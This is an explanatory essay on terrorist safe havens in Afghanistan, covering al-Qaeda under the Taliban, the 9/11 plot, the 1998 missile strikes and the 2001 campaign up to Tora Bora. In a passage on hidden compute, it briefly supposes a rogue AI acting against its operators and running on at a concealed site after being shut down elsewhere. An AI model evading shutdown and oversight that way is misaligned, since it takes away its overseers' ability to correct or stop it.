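# Terrorist Sanctuary in Afghanistan and the Costs of Denying Safe Haven by Force

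## What a terrorist safe haven is and how one can be denied by force

A terrorist safe haven, or sanctuary, is territory where an armed group can live, train and plan because the authorities there will not or cannot stop it. Afghanistan is the best-known case. From 1996 to 2001 the Taliban, an Islamist movement that ruled most of the country, sheltered al-Qaeda, which carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001 on New York and Washington. The United States invaded that autumn, fought in the region for twenty years, and withdrew in August 2021 as the Taliban retook power. This history provides evidence about what it takes, and what it costs, to remove an armed group's territorial base and prevent the group from regaining it.

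Al-Qaeda still operates in Afghanistan under Taliban rule, according to an assessment by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide (Rahmati, 2026, *25 Years After 9/11, Al-Qaeda Remains Active in Afghanistan*). One member state estimates that the group has at most 100 people there, 15 of them Arabs, according to a 3 December 2026 report by the UN Monitoring Team, which reports to the Security Council on al-Qaeda, the Islamic State and the Taliban (reported by the Dari-language news site Afghan Paper, 2026, *شورای امنیت*). The same UN report estimates that the Pakistani Taliban, a separate group at war with Pakistan, have 6,000 to 7,000 fighters in Afghanistan. Pakistan has responded to their attacks with air strikes.

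### Defining a safe haven

U.S. national security strategies have aimed to deny terrorists safe havens since 2002, according to *Combating Terrorism* (2011), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). The audit cites the State Department's working definition of a safe haven as an area of relative security where terrorists can recruit, train, raise funds and plan operations. Federal law adds a condition. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual country reports on terrorism* section, an area counts as a sanctuary only if its government consents to terrorists using it, or knowingly allows, tolerates or disregards that use. Read strictly, this excludes areas where the government fights the group and loses. Yet the State Department's list of thirteen havens in August 2010 included Somalia and the southern Philippines.

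*Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens* (Arsenault and Bacon, 2014) distinguishes a haven from an area of operations by how secure the group is there. In a haven, a group trains, recruits, raises money and communicates with little fear of counterterrorist action. A place where it regularly mounts attacks or lives in fear of detection is only an area of operations. A group can therefore lose its haven while staying in the same place, if enough pressure forces its members to spend their time hiding. It can regain the haven once the pressure stops.

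Arsenault and Bacon counted at least 39 groups with a haven somewhere, out of the 58 then on the American list of foreign terrorist organisations. The count shows how common havens are but does not measure how much they contribute to attacks, which is disputed. *Safe Havens Still Matter* (Poplin 2015) defends their importance against two critics who call it a myth.

### The groups and the Pakistani state

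Several organisations in the region have similar names and opposed aims.

- Al-Qaeda is the transnational jihadist organisation that Osama bin Laden led until his death in 2011. Its core consists of the senior leaders and those directly under them, while its affiliates are regional groups that have sworn allegiance to al-Qaeda's leader but largely run themselves.
- The Afghan Taliban governed Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001 and have governed it again since August 2021. Their aims lie inside Afghanistan.
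- The Haqqani network is a faction of the Afghan Taliban with long personal ties to al-Qaeda. During the American war it sheltered mainly in Pakistan's tribal areas, the districts along the Afghan border that Pakistan merged into a province in 2018.
- The TTP (Tehrik-e Taliban Pakistan, the Pakistani Taliban) fights the Pakistani state. The Afghan Taliban give it money and military support, according to the Monitoring Team.
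- ISIS-K (Islamic State Khorasan) is the Islamic State's branch in the region and an enemy of the Taliban. UN documents write ISIL-K.
- The ISI (Inter-Services Intelligence) is Pakistan's main intelligence service. It works closely with the army, and the two have sheltered some militant groups while fighting others.

### Will and capacity

After 2001 American officials often described havens as a product of "ungoverned spaces". Arsenault and Bacon object that many of the weakest states make poor refuges, because rival militias threaten newcomers, foreigners stand out, and the banks and roads that a group needs are missing. Arsenault and Bacon instead classify havens by the host government's will to act against a particular group and its capacity to remove that group from the place where it shelters. Both can vary within one country, and Pakistan in 2014 held havens of all three types in their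 classification.

A government-sponsored haven exists where the host government could evict the group but chooses not to. The Haqqani network had one in North Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal areas. The Pakistani army was conducting operations in the same district but left the network alone because it wanted influence in Afghanistan and a hedge against India there.

In a contested haven, the host government wants to remove the group but lacks the means. Arsenault and Bacon cite the TTP, which built its havens in Pakistan's tribal areas by challenging, and in some places displacing, the tribal elders through whom Pakistan governed the areas. Pakistan was willing to fight the TTP, but removing a group that has taken over local authority also requires putting another authority in its place.

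The hardest type is the government-enabled haven, where the host government supports the group and could not easily remove it even if it wanted to. Arsenault and Bacon put Lashkar-e-Tayyiba, the anti-Indian group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks, in this category. It ran a 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore, along with schools, ambulances and blood banks. They concede that the classification is arguable, since Pakistan's army had cultivated the group for decades and the group's camps were where the army was strongest. But they classify havens by what removing them would require. Lashkar-e-Tayyiba drew on the same Punjabi population as the army and had former officers in its ranks, so an assault on it might have split the army itself. The group had once depended on the army for money and training, but by 2014 it had grown beyond the army's ability to shut it down.

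The fourth combination, a host both willing and able to act, produces no haven but is hard to reach. In *Eliminating terrorist safe havens*, a shorter version of the argument, Arsenault and Bacon note that a haven can form if a government merely ignores the terrorists, while removing one usually takes political capital, money and troops.

The scheme is hard to apply in practice because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a host lacks the will or the capacity to act. A government that supports a group has good reason to claim it is too weak to fight the group, and it will not build the forces to do so. Arsenault and Bacon acknowledge both problems. They illustrate the scheme with one country and do not test it on a larger set of cases, so it is more useful for showing what an intervention would have to change than for predicting whether the intervention will succeed.

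Afghanistan shows the difficulty. Two months after the American withdrawal, Grimm (2021), in *What Kind of Safe Haven Is Afghanistan?*, classed it as government-enabled (Grimm wrote the 2014 paper under the name Arsenault). Grimm argued that the Taliban plainly supported most of the foreign fighters on their territory, and that it was unclear whether they could expel them. The exception was ISIS-K, which the Taliban were already fighting. Five years on, the Monitoring Team finds that the Taliban hold the country firmly and have limited ISIS-K's activity, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UN* (2026). The member state that counted at most 100 al-Qaeda members also assessed that the Taliban make them stay in their homes. If that is right, the Taliban could probably evict al-Qaeda and prefer to supervise it, which is closer to sponsorship. Their capacity to act against the much larger TTP is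 less certain, and the Monitoring Team judges only that the Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, is unable or unwilling to restrain it.

These judgements rest largely on intelligence from member states, some of which have disputes with the Taliban. The Taliban say the Islamic State is the only terrorist group in Afghanistan, but no member state supported that claim. Their government has rejected the December report (Afghan Islamic Press, *Afghanistan rejects report of UN Sanctions Monitoring Team*, 2026).

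### The means of forcible denial

Forcible denial means using military force to stop a group from using a territory or facility. Pressure on the host government is another tool. Sudan, which had invited bin Laden in, expelled al-Qaeda in 1996 when international pressure over its presence grew too great. This was a favourable case because Sudan was able to evict the group and needed only a reason, yet al-Qaeda still found a new host in Afghanistan. If such pressure fails, a state that wants to use force has five broad options, which differ greatly in what they require of it.

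The cheapest way to deny a safe haven by force is to threaten or punish the host state until it acts against the terrorists. Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili call this "triadic coercion" in *Triadic Coercion*, which studies seventy years of Israeli conflict with neighbouring states. South Asian Voices' *Analyzing Triadic Coercion in South Asia* cites another instance, President George W. Bush's demand after 11 September that the Taliban crack down on al-Qaeda. Pearlman and Atzili find that the host must be cohesive enough to decide on a crackdown and strong enough to carry it out, whereas coercion usually works better against weaker targets. In the early 1950s Israel retaliated against Egypt for raids by Palestinians from Egyptian-held territory, but Egypt's rulers could not stop the raids, though they wanted to. After 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser had a much stronger regime and a clear view of Israel's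 military power, and Egypt closed the border to raiders.

Israel's 2006 war in Lebanon had the opposite result. Israel bombed a weak state to make it restrain Hezbollah, a militia the state could not control. Hezbollah had been killing about four Israelis a year before the war. The war killed 165, roughly as many as would have died in forty years at the earlier rate, though Pearlman and Atzili grant that this rate might not have held. Their finding means that threats are suited to sponsored havens, where the state lacks the will to act, but can do little about contested ones, where it lacks the capacity.

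A state can strike a safe haven from afar, with missiles, aircraft or drones, without going through the host. To do so, it must know where the target will be when the weapon arrives, and it needs somewhere to fly from. Grimm wrote that after withdrawing from landlocked Afghanistan, the United States would need basing agreements with neighbouring countries for surveillance and perhaps for strikes. Arsenault and Bacon argue that strikes can take away the group's sense of safety and warn the host that its sovereignty is at risk, but strikes can fail at either purpose. When the United States fired cruise missiles into Afghanistan in 1998, after al-Qaeda had bombed two American embassies in Africa, the attack raised bin Laden's prestige and did not lead the Taliban to question their policy. Strikes that kill civilians can also rally the local population to the group.

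A raid puts soldiers on the ground for minutes or hours. They can identify the people they find, take prisoners and carry off documents, none of which a missile can do. But a raid requires more exact intelligence, a way in and out, and a willingness to lose soldiers or clash with the host's forces. Because the soldiers soon leave, a raid is better suited to a single person or building than to a territory.

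Overthrowing the host government removes the sponsor of a haven. It requires an army, or local allies who will serve as one, and then a successor government. Arsenault and Bacon regard it as a last resort. They write that a new government in Pakistan that wanted Lashkar-e-Tayyiba gone would only turn an enabled haven into a contested one unless it also had the institutions to act. The same applies to regime change in general, because force can replace an unwilling host within weeks, but the capacity to police remote districts takes far longer to build.

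Occupation is meant to fill that gap by using foreign troops to keep the group out while they train and pay a local government to take over. This requires large forces for an indefinite time and a local partner whom the population accepts. Arsenault and Bacon judge that building such a government is costly and likely to fail, though the results last if it works. They warn that extending a corrupt central government's reach can start new fighting. Defense Priorities, an American advocacy group that favours a narrower use of military force, argues that the Afghan mission had already succeeded when American forces broke al-Qaeda and punished the Taliban, and that nation building squandered the victory. An occupier's authority also stops at the border, and Grimm attributes part of the American failure in Afghanistan to the havens that the Afghan Taliban and the Haqqani network had in Pakistan.

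### Cost, durability and transferability

Cost is one of three tests that make it possible to compare attempts as different as a missile strike and a twenty-year war. It includes lives, money and political damage, whoever bears them. A campaign with low costs for the attacking state may be ruinous for people who live near the target. These costs are hard to add up. GAO found that the State Department's reporting left out at least fourteen American programmes that may have helped to deny terrorists a haven in Yemen. Officials told GAO's auditors that they often could not say whether a given activity served that purpose or another foreign policy aim.

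Durability is how long the group goes without a usable base, including after military action ends. By this measure, an air strike on a camp fails if the camp reopens a month later, even if every missile hit its target. Closing a haven in one country also fails if the same people open another across the border, unless the new one is markedly less safe or less useful to them.

Transferability is the extent to which a result would hold elsewhere. Much of what happened in Afghanistan depended on its mountains, its border with Pakistan and the personal ties between its rulers and the terrorists they sheltered. A lesson based on those features may not apply to another country, and is even less likely to apply to another kind of target.

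One such target is computing power. AI developers train and run their systems on large numbers of specialised chips, which, together with the power and cooling they need, are called compute. Compute is hidden when someone conceals its location, owner or use from the authorities that would restrict it. Some writers on AI risk expect governments to limit the most dangerous AI by controlling the chips, and they worry about facilities that escape the controls. People could continue training a forbidden system there. A rogue AI, meaning one that acts against its operators' wishes and is outside their control, might keep running there after its operators had shut it down everywhere else. These writers compare such a site to a terrorist base because it is a physical place on which a dangerous activity depends, under an authority that will not or cannot close it. A few of them propose using force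 against such sites. The distinction between will and capacity applies here too, since one government might run a secret data centre as a matter of policy, while another would willingly close one on its territory if it could find it.

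## Al-Qaeda's bases under the Taliban, 1996–2001

Osama bin Laden flew into Jalalabad, in eastern Afghanistan, on a leased aircraft in May 1996, and dozens of his followers came on later flights. Sudan had apparently seized everything he owned there when it expelled him. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks for the United States government and reported in 2004, judged that he had not been so weak since he was a newcomer to the Afghan war against the Soviets. Many members used the move as a chance to leave al-Qaeda. The group mounted no major operation of its own until 1998. The Commission attributes this largely to the loss of the Sudanese base, so the expulsion delayed al-Qaeda's major operations by perhaps two years.

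Bin Laden did not depend on the Taliban at first. A council of local Islamic leaders ran Jalalabad, and he kept in touch with Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, one of the Taliban's most militant opponents. In September 1996 the Taliban took Jalalabad and Kabul, and bin Laden attached himself to them. Officers of Pakistan's ISI, the Taliban's main patron, reportedly introduced him to the movement's leaders in Kandahar. The officers seem to have hoped that he would expand the camps near Khost, close to the Pakistani border, and open them to militants bound for Kashmir. The 9/11 Commission thinks he probably could not have returned to Afghanistan if Pakistan had objected.

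### The bargain with the Taliban

Al-Qaeda paid the Taliban roughly $10 million to $20 million a year for safe haven, according to the 9/11 Commission's *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland* (2004). The CIA put the group's budget at about $30 million a year, so between a third and two thirds of it went to the Taliban. Al-Qaeda also supplied fighters for the Taliban's war against the Northern Alliance, a mainly Tajik coalition led by Ahmed Shah Massoud. In exchange, the Taliban let al-Qaeda members enter and leave the country without visas, import weapons, drive with Defence Ministry number plates and carry cash on the state airline.

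The Taliban and al-Qaeda had different goals. *Separating the Taliban from al-Qaeda* (Strick van Linschoten and Kuehn, 2011) stresses that they often got on badly, and describes "considerable friction" before September 2001 in a passage quoted in Circling the Lion's Den's *Taliban and al-Qaeda 'distinct groups with different goals'* (2011). According to a report on the study in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, many Taliban leaders had been too young to play a large part in the war against the Soviets and had no close ties to al-Qaeda until they took power.

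Bin Laden's conduct strained his relations with the Taliban. He promised them that he would be discreet, then gave an inflammatory interview to CNN in March 1997. The Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, responded by "inviting" him to move to Kandahar, probably to watch him more closely. In July 1999 two prominent Arab jihadists emailed bin Laden about a "crisis" in his relations with Omar and feared that the Taliban might throw them out. A reporter later found the email on an al-Qaeda laptop (Common Dreams, 2011). The formal tie between the two men is also uncertain. According to West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Mustafa Hamid, an Egyptian jihadist who knew both camps, disputes that bin Laden ever personally swore allegiance to Omar.

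The contrary view, found in an article from the Center for Public Integrity, is that bin Laden and his men had become part of the regime, with a role in Taliban decisions and an integrated military role. The events of 2001 offer some support for both accounts. The Globalist reports that about three months before the attacks, Omar told visitors that bin Laden had pledged, orally and in writing, not to act against anyone from Afghan soil. That summer Omar reportedly opposed a major attack on the United States, and several senior al-Qaeda figures agreed with him. Bin Laden answered that Omar had no authority over jihad outside Afghanistan. Bin Laden was also useful to the Taliban at the time. Al-Qaeda assassins killed Massoud on 9 September, and the Taliban began their delayed offensive the next day. According to the 9/11 Commission, Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, hoped that Massoud's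 death would appease the Taliban after the attacks on America.

Al-Qaeda never lost its territory despite its friction with the Taliban. In Arsenault and Bacon's terms, this looks like a sponsored haven, since the Taliban could move bin Laden from city to city and grant or withhold permission for camps, and his associates thought the Taliban could expel him. By 2001, however, if they had expelled him, they would have lost a large subsidy and some of their best troops.

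### What the camps produced

American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 fighters trained in camps that bin Laden supported between 1996 and September 2001. The 9/11 Commission notes that no more than a few hundred of them seem to have joined al-Qaeda. The nineteen September 11 hijackers amounted to one or two in every thousand trainees. Much of the training was for other wars, including those in Kashmir, Chechnya and Afghanistan. Recruits practised with firearms, heavy weapons and explosives, learned to read terrain, and got used to military discipline.

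The camps also allowed al-Qaeda to screen many volunteers and keep the few it wanted. New arrivals filled in a form about their education, past jobs, route and reasons for coming, which helped the group catch spies and find useful skills. Hani Hanjour, who later piloted one of the four aircraft hijacked on September 11, wrote on his form that he had trained as a pilot. The form also asked whether the recruit would take part in a suicide operation, and Atef interviewed those who said yes. Bin Laden lectured at the camps and invited promising men to his compound outside Kandahar. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who managed the September 11 plot, said under interrogation that bin Laden could assess a trainee in about ten minutes, according to the 9/11 Commission.

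This network also produced plots that al-Qaeda's leaders did not direct. The 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat* describes two that police and customs officers broke up in late 1999. A cell in Jordan had sent recruits to Afghanistan and planned to attack a hotel, border crossings and Christian sites. Ahmed Ressam, an Algerian who had trained in Afghanistan in 1998, tried to drive explosives from Canada into the United States to bomb Los Angeles airport, a plan that was essentially his own. A count of al-Qaeda's own attacks therefore understates what the camps made possible.

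Donors, mostly in Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, supplied nearly all of al-Qaeda's money, some of it through charities. American officials long believed, wrongly, that bin Laden funded the group from a private fortune. His family gave him about $1 million a year until 1994, and the Saudi government then froze the proceeds when the family sold his share of its company. Little of al-Qaeda's money went on attacks. The September 11 plot cost $400,000 to $500,000 over nearly two years, or about one per cent of the group's spending in that time.

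Al-Qaeda's work on unconventional weapons produced much less, and the group carried out no attack with them. In 2001 Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian scientist, spent several months trying to produce anthrax for al-Qaeda in a laboratory near Kandahar airport. American agencies also received reports that al-Qaeda was working on chemical weapons and trying to buy nuclear material.

### The September 11 plot by place

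Much of what is known about the plot comes from captured al-Qaeda members. The 9/11 Commission tried to corroborate their statements, but it saw only written reports of the interrogations and could not question the prisoners or the interrogators. Travel, bank and telephone records document the hijackers' movements, so these are more certain than the conversations in Afghanistan.

The idea for the September 11 attacks came from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who was not a member of al-Qaeda when he proposed it to bin Laden at Tora Bora, in eastern Afghanistan, in mid-1996. Mohammed says that he and his nephew began thinking about aircraft as weapons in 1994, when he was in the Philippines working on a plan to bomb American airliners over the Pacific. He went to bin Laden because he needed an organisation with money and people willing to die. Bin Laden did not commit himself at the meeting and approved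 the plan only in late 1998 or early 1999. In the spring of 1999 the two men and Atef met near Kandahar and drew up a first list of targets, and bin Laden chose four experienced fighters to carry out the attack.

He sent the four to an elite course at Mes Aynak, a camp in an abandoned copper mine near Kabul. Three of them then spent a week or two in Karachi, Pakistan, where Mohammed taught them some English phrases and how to read airline timetables, rent a flat and use the internet. None of this training taught them to fly, and two of the four were Yemenis, who had much more trouble than Saudis in getting American visas. Mohammed therefore added a second set of hijackings in East Asia, which the Yemenis could carry out without American visas or flying lessons.

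Malaysia was the staging post for both halves of the plot. It admitted citizens of Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states without a visa and had a reputation for lax treatment of Islamist militants. The four met in Sufaat's flat in Kuala Lumpur in January 2000. One of the Yemenis had already flown around the region to study airline security. The two Saudis, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, went on to Los Angeles by way of Bangkok. Bin Laden cancelled the Asian half that spring because he thought the two halves would be too hard to coordinate.

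By then al-Qaeda had found better candidates to be pilots. Mohamed Atta, Marwan al-Shehhi, Ziad Jarrah and Ramzi Binalshibh had become extremists as students in Hamburg, where their circle met at a mosque and a shared flat. They wanted to fight the Russians in Chechnya, but an al-Qaeda operative in Germany told them that Chechnya was hard to reach and that they should train in Afghanistan first. They reached Kandahar in late 1999, and within weeks they had sworn loyalty to bin Laden and received their mission, with Atta in command. No evidence connects them to al-Qaeda before that journey. They returned to Germany in early 2000, shaved or trimmed their beards, replaced their passports and looked for flight schools. American consular officials repeatedly refused Binalshibh a visa, so he coordinated the plot from outside the United States.

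The thirteen men assigned to storm the cockpits on September 11 trained in al-Qaeda's Afghan camps. Bin Laden personally chose them, mostly between the summer of 2000 and April 2001. Twelve were Saudis, and several had set out for Chechnya. They got American visas in Saudi Arabia, returned to Afghanistan for training in hijacking, and then travelled through the United Arab Emirates, where helpers bought them tickets and traveller's cheques. In the United States, the pilots learned or practised flying, took surveillance flights and picked the date. Atta and Binalshibh settled many of the remaining details in Spain in July 2001.

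In Afghanistan, the plot's leaders could safely meet, argue, change the plan and replace people over more than two years. They also found committed volunteers there. The Hamburg students and several of the Saudis had been heading for another war, and al-Qaeda could redirect them because it had a place to receive them openly. Staff at an office at Kandahar airport altered passports. But no one learned to fly a jet at the base. The pilots had gained their languages and ease in the West from years abroad, and the plotters got visas from consulates and moved money through ordinary banks. Sceptics of the importance of safe havens later emphasized the Hamburg cell for that reason.

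### The missile strikes of August 1998

The United States made only one serious attempt to use force against the bases before September 2001. On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. The next day George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told President Clinton's senior advisers that terrorist leaders, including bin Laden, were about to gather at a camp near Khost. The camp was away from towns, and several hundred militants were likely to attend. On 20 August Navy ships in the Arabian Sea fired cruise missiles at the camps to kill bin Laden and his lieutenants. The United States also fired missiles at a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the CIA linked to nerve gas.

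Most of the missiles hit their targets. They killed 20 to 30 people in the camps and probably missed bin Laden by a few hours, according to a CIA review cited in the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* (2004). Some of the dead were Pakistanis whom the ISI was training for Kashmir. A stray missile killed several people in a Pakistani village. The missiles had to cross Pakistan, which might have mistaken them for an Indian attack, so an American general went to reassure Pakistan's army chief. Officials in Washington later wondered whether a Pakistani had warned the Taliban or bin Laden. No independent evidence has confirmed the CIA's claim about the Sudanese plant.

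The strikes destroyed the camp near Khost, and al-Qaeda replaced it within months. Mes Aynak opened in 1999 and was briefly the group's only working camp, until the Taliban let the group open another, al-Faruq, near Kandahar. At least seven of the September 11 hijackers did their basic training at al-Faruq. Bin Laden took on more bodyguards and began unpredictably changing where he slept, which made another attempt to kill him harder.

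At first the strikes seemed to make the Taliban more cooperative. Two days afterwards Omar told a State Department official that they were counterproductive but that he was open to talks. He also asked for evidence of bin Laden's involvement, according to Common Dreams (2010), and three weeks later bin Laden publicly appeared to accept a Taliban ban on attacking other states from Afghanistan. Yet in September Omar refused outright to give him up. Before the strikes Omar had promised the Saudi intelligence chief, Prince Turki, that he would expel bin Laden, but he had taken no visible step to keep that promise, so the missiles may not explain the reversal.

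Richard Clarke, the White House coordinator for counterterrorism, wanted to keep hitting the camps whenever a target appeared. He argued that repeated attacks might persuade the Taliban to hand over bin Laden. Pentagon leaders saw little sense in using expensive missiles on what General Hugh Shelton, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called "jungle gym" camps. Clinton and his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, also feared that another miss would win bin Laden recruits.

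### Demands and sanctions

In April 1998, months before the embassy bombings, an American delegation to Kabul asked the Taliban to expel bin Laden. The Taliban replied that they did not know where he was and that he was no threat to the United States. After the August strikes, Washington warned that it would hold the Taliban responsible for any further attack by his network. Saudi Arabia suspended diplomatic relations after Omar refused in September to hand bin Laden over, so in practice only Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates still recognized the Taliban.

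The UN Security Council imposed economic and travel sanctions on the Taliban in October 1999. Omar reshuffled his cabinet and hinted that bin Laden might leave, but at the end of the year the Taliban's ministers unanimously resolved to stand by bin Laden. In December 2000 the Council added an arms embargo to hamper the Taliban's war against Massoud, but Pakistani military aid continued. The 9/11 Commission found that the sanctions had no visible effect on Omar, who cared little about foreign trade and refused to meet non-Muslims. He had executed at least one subordinate who opposed his policy on bin Laden. Two State Department officials suggested that the Saudis offer $250 million for bin Laden, but Clarke objected to enriching a regime like the Taliban, and the idea was dropped.

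Pakistan had far more influence over the Taliban, including control over their oil supplies. But it wanted a friendly Afghanistan, and the United States had little left to offer it or threaten it with. American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme already ruled out most incentives, and US officials feared that harsher penalties would bankrupt a nuclear-armed state. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif offered to have Pakistani commandos capture bin Laden, and the United States agreed to help train them. A coup removed Sharif in October 1999 and ended the plan. An American general asked the new ruler, Pervez Musharraf, for help that December, but Musharraf declined because of the political backlash he would face at home.

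### Plans to capture or kill bin Laden

The CIA's most developed plan to capture bin Laden came before the embassy bombings. Its officers had mapped Tarnak Farms, his walled compound near Kandahar airport, and identified the house where he was most likely to sleep. A group of Afghan tribesmen would enter at night, seize him and hold him until an American plane could collect him. The CIA rehearsed the operation several times, the last in May 1998. Its lead officer in the field put the chance of capturing or killing him at about 40 per cent, while headquarters told the attorney general it was 30 per cent. Tenet says he cancelled the raid on the advice of his senior operations officers. Officers in the field were told that the reasons were the risk to civilians and the tribesmen, and the possible recriminations if bin Laden died. After the bombings Clinton authorised the tribesmen to try again,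 and in December he allowed them to kill bin Laden if they could not capture him. The tribesmen reported several ambushes, but the CIA doubted that these had happened.

The administration considered missile strikes on bin Laden three more times. In December 1998 an informant reported that he was spending the night at a residence in Kandahar. One general predicted well over 200 civilian casualties, an intelligence officer predicted half as many, and Clinton's advisers decided against a strike. Later reports suggested that bin Laden had left before the missiles could have landed. In February 1999 he was visiting a desert hunting camp where an Emirati prince might also have been staying, and he moved on before anyone gave an order. The best chance probably came in May 1999, when several sources tracked him around Kandahar for five days and nights. Tenet reportedly put the odds that the intelligence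 was right at no better than even. American aircraft had just bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, which may have made officials more cautious.

By the end of 1999 the CIA estimated that the tribesmen had less than a 10 per cent chance of capturing bin Laden and that Massoud's forces had less than a 15 per cent chance. It thought American special forces would have a 95 per cent chance if they were sent, but put the chance that they would be sent below 5 per cent. The special forces would have needed bases near Afghanistan and probably months in the region, and the military had not presented the president with such a plan. Officials told the 9/11 Commission that an invasion was almost unthinkable at the time. By the end of August 1998 bin Laden had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and few people in government expected him to kill thousands.

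In the autumn of 2000 the CIA flew the Predator, a slow surveillance drone, over Afghanistan from Uzbekistan to get better intelligence. Its cameras showed a tall man in white robes at Tarnak Farms whom analysts took to be bin Laden. But the drone carried no weapon, and a cruise missile strike would have come hours after a sighting. Engineers fitted the Predator with missiles and tested it in 2001, while the CIA and the Pentagon argued over who would pay for it and who would give the order to fire. The armed version did not fly over Afghanistan until after September 11.

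## The invasion of 2001 and al-Qaeda's escape

The attacks of 11 September quickly made an invasion politically possible. Congress authorised force against those responsible by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. In a November poll, 89 per cent of Americans supported invading Afghanistan, according to Folse's *Operation Enduring Freedom* (2022), a US Army history.

### The ultimatum

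Before the attacks, the United States had mainly asked the Taliban to give up bin Laden. In his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress* on 20 September, Bush (2001) demanded that they hand over all of al-Qaeda's leaders, every other terrorist in the country, and everyone who supported them. The Taliban also had to close every training camp permanently, let Americans inspect the camps, and free the foreigners they had imprisoned. Bush ruled out negotiation and said the Taliban would hand over the terrorists or "share in their fate".

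Taliban clerics met in Kabul and advised Mullah Omar to expel bin Laden. Omar refused. He doubted that bin Laden was responsible and that the Americans would attack, and he thought that giving in would violate Islam and the Pashtun code of hospitality and make him look weak. Meanwhile, the CIA's station chief in Islamabad, Robert Grenier, met senior Taliban figures and urged them to surrender bin Laden or remove Omar. According to *Why Was a Negotiated Peace Always Out of Reach in Afghanistan?* (Brooking 2022), the Taliban figures seemed unable to decide and were probably trying to delay an attack. The talks ended when the bombing began on 7 October.

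Pressure worked better on Pakistan. The United States demanded landing and overflight rights, intelligence on al-Qaeda, and an end to Pakistani support for the Taliban if they kept sheltering bin Laden. Musharraf agreed, partly because he feared that Washington would otherwise work with India.

### How the campaign worked

General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the region, offered Bush three options: cruise missiles, missiles with heavy bombers, or both plus a small ground force. Bush chose the third. His planners worried that thousands of foreign soldiers would provoke a revolt among the Pashtuns, Afghanistan's largest ethnic group. The CIA and Army special forces would instead supply money, advice and air support to the Northern Alliance and other militias, which would do most of the fighting. The militias in the north had 12,000 to 15,000 men, while Folse puts the Taliban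 at 45,000, alongside nearly 2,700 al-Qaeda and other foreign fighters.

In the first month American air strikes destroyed the Taliban's radar and aircraft and most of al-Qaeda's camps, but the Taliban kept control of most regions. The change in November was that many more Americans were on the ground to direct the aircraft, according to a 2002 essay by the military analyst Michael O'Hanlon, reprinted in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Tora Bora Revisited* (2009). Ten special forces teams were in the country by mid-November, up from three a month earlier, while the number of combat flights had already levelled off at about 100 a day.

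Each American team had about a dozen soldiers. The first to reach the front landed by helicopter on 19 October and joined Abdul Rashid Dostum, an Uzbek commander whose men fought on horseback. When the militias attacked, the Taliban fired back and revealed their positions. The Americans worked out the coordinates with laser range finders and satellite positioning, and aircraft dropped bombs that usually landed within 10 to 15 metres of the target. The militias then charged the remaining Taliban. In early November one northern commander, Bariullah Khan, attacked without telling his American team, and the Taliban cut down hundreds of his men.

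The main cities fell within two months, though accounts differ by a day or so on some of the dates.

| City | Date of fall | Days after first air strikes | How it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazar-e Sharif | 10 November | 34 | About 3,300 militiamen, with Hazara support, drove some 2,000 Taliban from a mountain pass south of the city |
| Kabul | 14 November | 38 | The Taliban fled as the Northern Alliance arrived |
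| Kunduz | 23 November | 47 | Several thousand defenders surrendered after a siege |
| Kandahar | 7 December | 61 | The Taliban left, and a militia with American advisers drove in unopposed |

Defections sped up the collapse. The force advancing on Kunduz grew from 4,000 to nearly 16,000 on the way, as local men and some of the Taliban changed sides.

In *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, Stephen Biddle (2002) drew on 45 interviews with participants and an inspection of the terrain. He found a "surprisingly orthodox" campaign in which heavy firepower decided a contest between two sizeable armies. He rejected both the view of some commentators that commandos and precision bombs were a new model of war that could bring victory to almost any local ally, and the view of others that the campaign was a fluke. Precision weapons were crucial, he argued, but they needed a ground force at least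 as well trained and equipped as its opponents. The Northern Alliance provided one. The month of bombing without a ground offensive supports his argument, as does Bariullah Khan's offensive without bombing. Biddle warned that the method would fail against a determined enemy if the local ally was not good enough.

### Tora Bora

Bin Laden left Kabul before it fell and by the end of November had reached Tora Bora, a stretch of mountains about six miles by six, south-east of Jalalabad and a few miles from Pakistan. He had fortified its caves during the war against the Soviets and knew the smugglers' trails across the border. Estimates of the fighters with him range from 500 to 3,000, with a consensus of about 1,000.

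Fewer than 100 American commandos and CIA officers faced them. The CIA had also hired two minor warlords, Hazrat Ali and Haji Zaman Ghamsharik, who had about 2,000 men between them and distrusted each other. Pakistan was supposed to guard the border with about 4,000 soldiers and a paramilitary force, the Frontier Corps. American aircraft made up to 100 strikes a day, and on 9 December one dropped a 15,000-pound bomb. But the warlords' men went back down the mountain every night, so the Americans could not hold the ground they took.

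On 11 December Ghamsharik reported that al-Qaeda wanted to surrender and needed a truce to come down. The Americans reluctantly paused the bombing overnight, but nobody surrendered, and as many as 800 fighters may have escaped. Bin Laden stayed, wrote his will on 14 December, and left with his bodyguards around 16 December. They crossed the passes unopposed, on foot and horseback, with help from Afghans and Pakistanis they had paid in advance. His exact route remained unknown even after his death, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

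Several officers had asked for more troops. Gary Berntsen, the CIA's commander in Afghanistan, requested 800 Army Rangers. Henry Crumpton, who ran the agency's Afghan campaign from headquarters, asked Franks to move more than 1,000 Marines from their base near Kandahar to block the passes. At the end of November, Crumpton told Bush in person that the Afghan militias were not up to the job. The Delta Force commander at Tora Bora, who uses the pen name Dalton Fury, proposed crossing the peaks from the Pakistani side with oxygen. He also proposed dropping mines on the escape routes. His superiors rejected both ideas.

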